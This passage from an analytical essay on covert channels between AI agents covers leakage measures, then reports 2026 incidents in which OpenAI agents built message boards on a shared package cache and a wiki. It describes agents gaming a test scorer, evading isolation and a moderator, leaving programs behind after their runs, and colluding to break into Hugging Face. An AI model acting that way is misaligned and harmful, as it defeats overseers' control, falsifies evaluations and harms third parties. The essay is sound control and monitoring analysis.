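where the sum runs over all possible secrets and the maximum over all possible guesses. After the leak, the receiver updates the probabilities and chooses the best guess again. The leakage is the increase in the average gain, expressed as either a ratio or a difference.

Suppose a record has 1,000 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one bit records whether a person has a certain diagnosis. A sends B one bit of the record. B then guesses the diagnosis and gains one point if correct and nothing if wrong. The table shows B's chance of guessing correctly.

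| What B wants to know | Bit that A sends | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record | Any | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹ |
| The diagnosis | A different one | 50% | 50% |
| The diagnosis | The diagnosis | 50% | 100% |

The mutual information between the record and what B receives is one bit in every row. B's chance of guessing the whole record doubles but remains negligible, whereas doubling its chance of guessing the diagnosis, from one half to one, makes B certain of it.

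*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) gives a similar example with 1,000 users, each with a random ten-bit password. A program reveals one user's password. For an attacker who needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance of success rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who needs any one, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, so only the difference between the chances before and after shows in which case the leak matters.

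What a correct guess is worth can matter as much as how often guesses are correct. In another of their examples, one person in 125 has cancer, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. Even after a positive result, the chance of cancer is only about 9%, so someone who just wants to be right most often will guess "no cancer" whatever the result, and the test doesn't help them. But if correctly identifying a case is worth 124 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy person, the test raises the average gain by 83%.

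Schroeder de Witt objects that gain-based measures of leakage specify the gain in advance, whereas agents can choose which fact to leak. An operator who doesn't know what the agents want can use versions that don't require this knowledge. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage* also considers the largest leakage over all gain functions, and *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* takes the maximum over everything the receiver might try to guess about the secret.

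Alvim and colleagues explain that a channel's capacity limits how much a leak can multiply the receiver's average gain, provided the gain function has no negative values. A signal of k bits can therefore multiply that gain by at most 2ᵏ.

With a one-bit signal, B has at most two responses, one for each value of the signal. Without the signal, B could use either response every time. Whenever B succeeds with the signal, one of these fixed responses would have succeeded too, so B's success rate can't exceed the sum of their success rates. The better fixed response must therefore succeed at least half as often as B does with the signal.

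If the agents in the payments example didn't mind an investigation, they would attempt the fraud even without a message. They would succeed half the time and cost the company $250,000 on average. A's bit would double that to $500,000. The bit made a larger difference before only because the agents counted an investigation as a loss, which the limit doesn't cover. Without the bit, they would not have risked an investigation, and with it they could attempt the fraud safely.

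One bit can't do the same for a fraud that B has only a one-in-a-million chance of completing by guessing. It raises that chance to at most two in a million, and B would need about 20 bits to be certain of success. A very small channel is therefore most dangerous when the agents could already succeed fairly often by guessing, and only the consequences of a wrong guess deter them.

### What the argument leaves open

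Schroeder de Witt's note is conceptual and reports no experiment, but an appendix cites other papers as evidence for the assumptions, including several that Schroeder de Witt co-wrote and one that is unpublished. From the evidence on tacit coordination, Schroeder de Witt concludes that shared salience is "empirically plausible". That evidence includes an experiment by Aharon and colleagues, which tested whether models choose the same option from a short list. Most of the models' agreement didn't depend on having a partner in mind, and the task is very different from two agents independently settling on the same damaging fact in a large file. A direct test would give one agent the file, let it send a single bit to another, and measure how much better the second agent did than it would by guessing.

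Agents with weaker conventions may need only a slightly larger channel. Suppose a file contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts and none stands out. If both agents know the order of the facts, one can tell the other which fact it means with ten bits and give the answer with one more. An operator who relies on the agents not sharing a sense of what matters gains only ten bits of protection. Giving each agent a differently ordered and labelled copy of the file would protect more, but would also make honest references to the file harder to understand.

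The agents still need a convention for the signal. In the payments example, B must know where to look for A's bit and which value means "odd".

A can also use a short signal only to choose among plans that B already has, and k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ plans. This is enough for a task with a few foreseeable options, but an agent that finds an unexpected bug in a compiler needs a longer message to describe it.

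Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as agents improve, because planning, tool use and an understanding of other agents all help them coordinate over a small channel. Better monitors would also help the operator, but the note argues that they wouldn't offset the agents' gains, because monitors mainly find channels and reduce their capacity, and agents need very little capacity. This prediction isn't based on measurements. It also doesn't account for operators using more capable systems to find and limit the worst things agents could do together, which the note recommends.

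Limiting capacity still works well against harm that requires leaking a lot of data, and Schroeder de Witt agrees. Someone who wants a ten-megabyte customer file gets almost nothing from 32 bits. Gligor's limits for satellite images and for an encryption key differ greatly because the images contain far more data.

Sometimes the operator can reduce the harm that a single bit makes possible. The payments fraud needs only one bit because the auditor checks either all the odd-numbered invoices or all the even-numbered ones. If the auditor instead checks 500 of the 1,000 at random, A needs about 995 bits to tell B exactly which ones will go unchecked. With one bit, A can tell B whether a single invoice they agreed on beforehand will be checked. Half the time it won't be, and the agents get $1,000. The average loss falls from $500,000 to $500, with the same channel and the same number of invoices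 checked.

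## What happened when OpenAI's isolated agents shared writable services

In 2026, two groups of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages although OpenAI had given them no tool for doing so. One group used a server for installing software, and the other used a public wiki that it should only have been able to read. These episodes show what large numbers of capable agents did with shared state and allow a rough estimate of what a limit would have changed, though nobody set them up as experiments.

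### From the first note to the rebuilt server

OpenAI runs many of its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that it tries to isolate from the internet and usually from each other. The agents still need to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal server running a product called Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet and cached them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory doesn't separate its users' activity, so agents could notice which packages others were installing. By the purge test, this gave them a channel before any of them wrote a message.

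The first message came on 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own. They used a login OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they didn't have to exploit any flaw.

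OpenAI had some early warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable.

OpenAI did more this time. On 5 and 6 July it removed the shared login from new runs, blocked a route agents had used to gain administrator rights, restricted the kinds of request agents could make, and moved them to a rebuilt server. The rebuild erased the messages as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating.

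Testing resumed on 7 July, and the first agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21:00 UTC. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were exchanging messages on the new server. At about 23:00, another agent, unaware of them, started what became the main board by creating a folder in the cache, which it had discovered it could do about seven hours earlier. It used the folder's 47-character name to ask for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. Other agents could list the folders and read their names. Creating a folder required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

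OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but every agent could still see and change the names of folders in the cache. Kemmerer's matrix would have shown these names as a possible channel.

Erasing the messages also did not change the agents' habits. Most agents on the new board ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced this. It thinks this made the idea of a new board more obvious to them. One-way flow within each run would not have prevented the habit from passing from earlier agents to later ones, because it passed through the model's weights.

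### How 1,200 agents divided the work

The agents on the new board were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July.

Which agents took part seems to have depended largely on how much they needed help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that OpenAI allowed more reasoning were also more likely to find the board. Most agents never used the channel, but that should not much reassure an operator who runs tens of thousands of them.

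The 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in total. These took up only about 6% of the roughly 20 million entries in that part of the cache, but the agents could find them easily because they started each message with "zz". Their usual tool for reading the cache listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so the messages came first.

Agents often understood messages that look too terse to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. The first mailbox never received a message, but other agents copied the second. Agents also adopted the words HOLD and VETO to keep each other from interfering with shared work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their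 messages cryptographically.

Most of the work concerned the program that scored the test. The agents had quickly found a way to calculate any task's flag without solving the task, but they believed the scorer would reject a flag if the record of their work showed they had obtained it the wrong way. About ten hours after the main board started, an agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had founded the board and began assigning jobs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed parts of their jobs on, and of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

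Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances but give the others useful information.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long run. In the clearest example, agents learned part of the command that started the scorer. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't see what happens next. With the board, however, an agent could leave behind a small program that reported to the others after the agent's run had ended, and one such report revealed part of the command. This required a channel because the agents that used the information had not been there to observe it.

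The other examples are less certain. The group built modified, solvable versions of many impossible tasks and maintained shared tools for reaching the internet. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how difficult these things were without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer, but they didn't need one, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The flags they had calculated would have passed.

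The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of the same search for information about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, agents found and shared a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other work to join in. About 700 agents took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

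This was collusion. Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

### How far the evidence goes

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. OpenAI agreed the questions with them, set the period they could examine and could redact anything that wasn't public. They write that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. They couldn't run the main model themselves.

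They also couldn't read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The agents doing the analysis once overlooked a large amount of data and once invented differences between two datasets. The message counts come largely from matching fixed patterns in the text, so they are probably more reliable than the accounts of what agents were trying to do.

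A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison. The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, and nobody has published a rerun of the test in which each agent had its own package server. Such a rerun could show how much the board helped and how often a lone agent would have attacked Hugging Face. A lone agent might sometimes have done so. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used an exposed Hugging Face login, apparently on its own initiative.

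### What one message a day would have changed

The main board was in use for about 121 hours between its first message and the end of 13 July. On average, the agents sent about 580 messages and files an hour, and each agent sent 58 over the whole period. Folder names have a length limit, so the agents had to split each file across many names. About 5,200 files filled roughly 970,000 entries, or nearly 190 entries per file.

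Estimates of what would have happened if OpenAI had limited each agent to one message per calendar day assume that the same agents would have found the board at the same times.

| Period | What the cap counts | Actual number | Most that the cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three hours | Text messages | 1,188 | 106 |
| 8 to 13 July | Messages and whole files | Over 70,000 | 7,200 |
| 8 to 13 July | Cache entries | 1.1 million | 7,200 |

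The first limit is 106 because 53 agents posted in those three hours, and the period included midnight, so each agent could have used two days' allowances. The 7,200 figure assumes all 1,200 agents were present on all six days. Many joined only on 10 or 11 July, and many stopped early on 12 July, so the true limit would have been much lower.

The effect of the cap depends on what counts as a message. If each cache entry counted, one agent would have needed about six months to send an average file, and the agents could hardly have shared tools or long notes. If a whole file counted as one message, an agent could have put everything it had to report that day into a single file, so the cap would have limited back-and-forth conversation more than the amount of information shared.

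Either way, the agents could still have shared some of the most important news. The request that started the board fit in one folder name. An agent that hadn't used up its allowance could also have announced in one message that it had found working logins. Since the cap applies only to writing, hundreds of agents could have read it within minutes.

The attack probably required more discussion. About 21 hours after the agents first read Hugging Face's files, a large share of them stopped running, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. At the board's average rate, agents would have sent about 12,000 messages in that time. Under the cap, 700 agents could have sent at most 1,400, including a second allowance after midnight. The cap might have delayed the attack until most of the agents had stopped, but only because their runs happened to end.

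### The DSE wiki

A separate episode came to light in September. In a report on the website collusion.wiki, independent researchers describe about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, a German site for software developers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they found a way to post through it. The researchers believe this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

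The agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits, usually in five rounds. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a 43-minute break, and then only 65 seconds for a later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent further along knew something useful that those behind it could not work out from their instructions, and it could pass this on in a sentence. An agent that learned the next question during its break had many more minutes to find the answer.

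Several pieces of evidence pointed to OpenAI:

- The agents gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Of about 17,000 edits on the wiki, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses.
- Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's web-reading tool.
- People at addresses registered to OpenAI began visiting the pages on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day.

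Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode after Reuters revealed it. Until then, it was possible that a customer running OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud had produced some of this evidence, though the researchers thought this unlikely because of the cost and scale, with more than 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the same researchers had later found traces of agents that seem to be OpenAI's on other websites.

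The wiki's human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator removed pages one at a time every evening for six weeks. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, or one every 47 seconds. The programmer Simon Willison writes in a timeline on his blog that the agents noticed on 19 June that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", which would be deleted last.

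Even without the backups, deleting pages every evening would have had little effect, because a page posted in the morning stayed up for hours and an agent working on a task needed it only for minutes. Apart from a few final edits on 1 and 2 July, the posting stopped on 22 June, probably because OpenAI intervened.

A cap of one message per agent per day would have made less difference on the wiki than on the package server. Agents made 17,000 edits under 3,700 names, an average of fewer than five per name. If each name belonged to one agent that was active for a single day, the cap would still have allowed about 3,700 posts, and a single wiki page can hold a long list of questions and answers. The wiki also couldn't have enforced the cap by name, since agents chose their own names.

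The researchers saw only what the agents posted, not the reasoning that OpenAI records. They don't know whether the agents were in training or taking a test. The wiki doesn't save edits of 64 characters or fewer, so some deleted text can't be recovered. Nobody has published a comparison of the agents' scores with and without the wiki, so how much it helped them is unknown.

### OpenAI's position and its remedies

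OpenAI says that "agent communication is not problematic behavior on its own". It trains some models to delegate work to other agents and gives them a tool for it. By its account, the problem in July was that agents with different tasks found their own way to collaborate outside those limits. This fits the distinction between cooperation and collusion, but honest help between agents also undermines a test of individual ability. Most messages in the board's first hours were about finding valid solutions, and a score obtained with that help would not have shown what one agent could do alone.

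After the attack, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and later removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. It says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk agents can still reach, and putting two independent layers of network controls around those agents. Some of them will still be able to use a service that provides cached copies of web pages. In its published plan, OpenAI does not promise each agent a separate cache, and a shared cache could be another channel.

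OpenAI is also expanding its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The two steps could take an hour, in which agents could send about 400 messages at the average rate of the board's first three hours. On 8 July, one hour was long enough for an agent to post the idea for calculating any task's flag. But the attack on Hugging Face came more than two days later, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

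Other changes aim to make agents less inclined to use such channels. OpenAI is training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. The second change may matter more, since nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had solved. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. That test doesn't measure how often agents leave each other messages, which they had started doing in May without breaking into anything.
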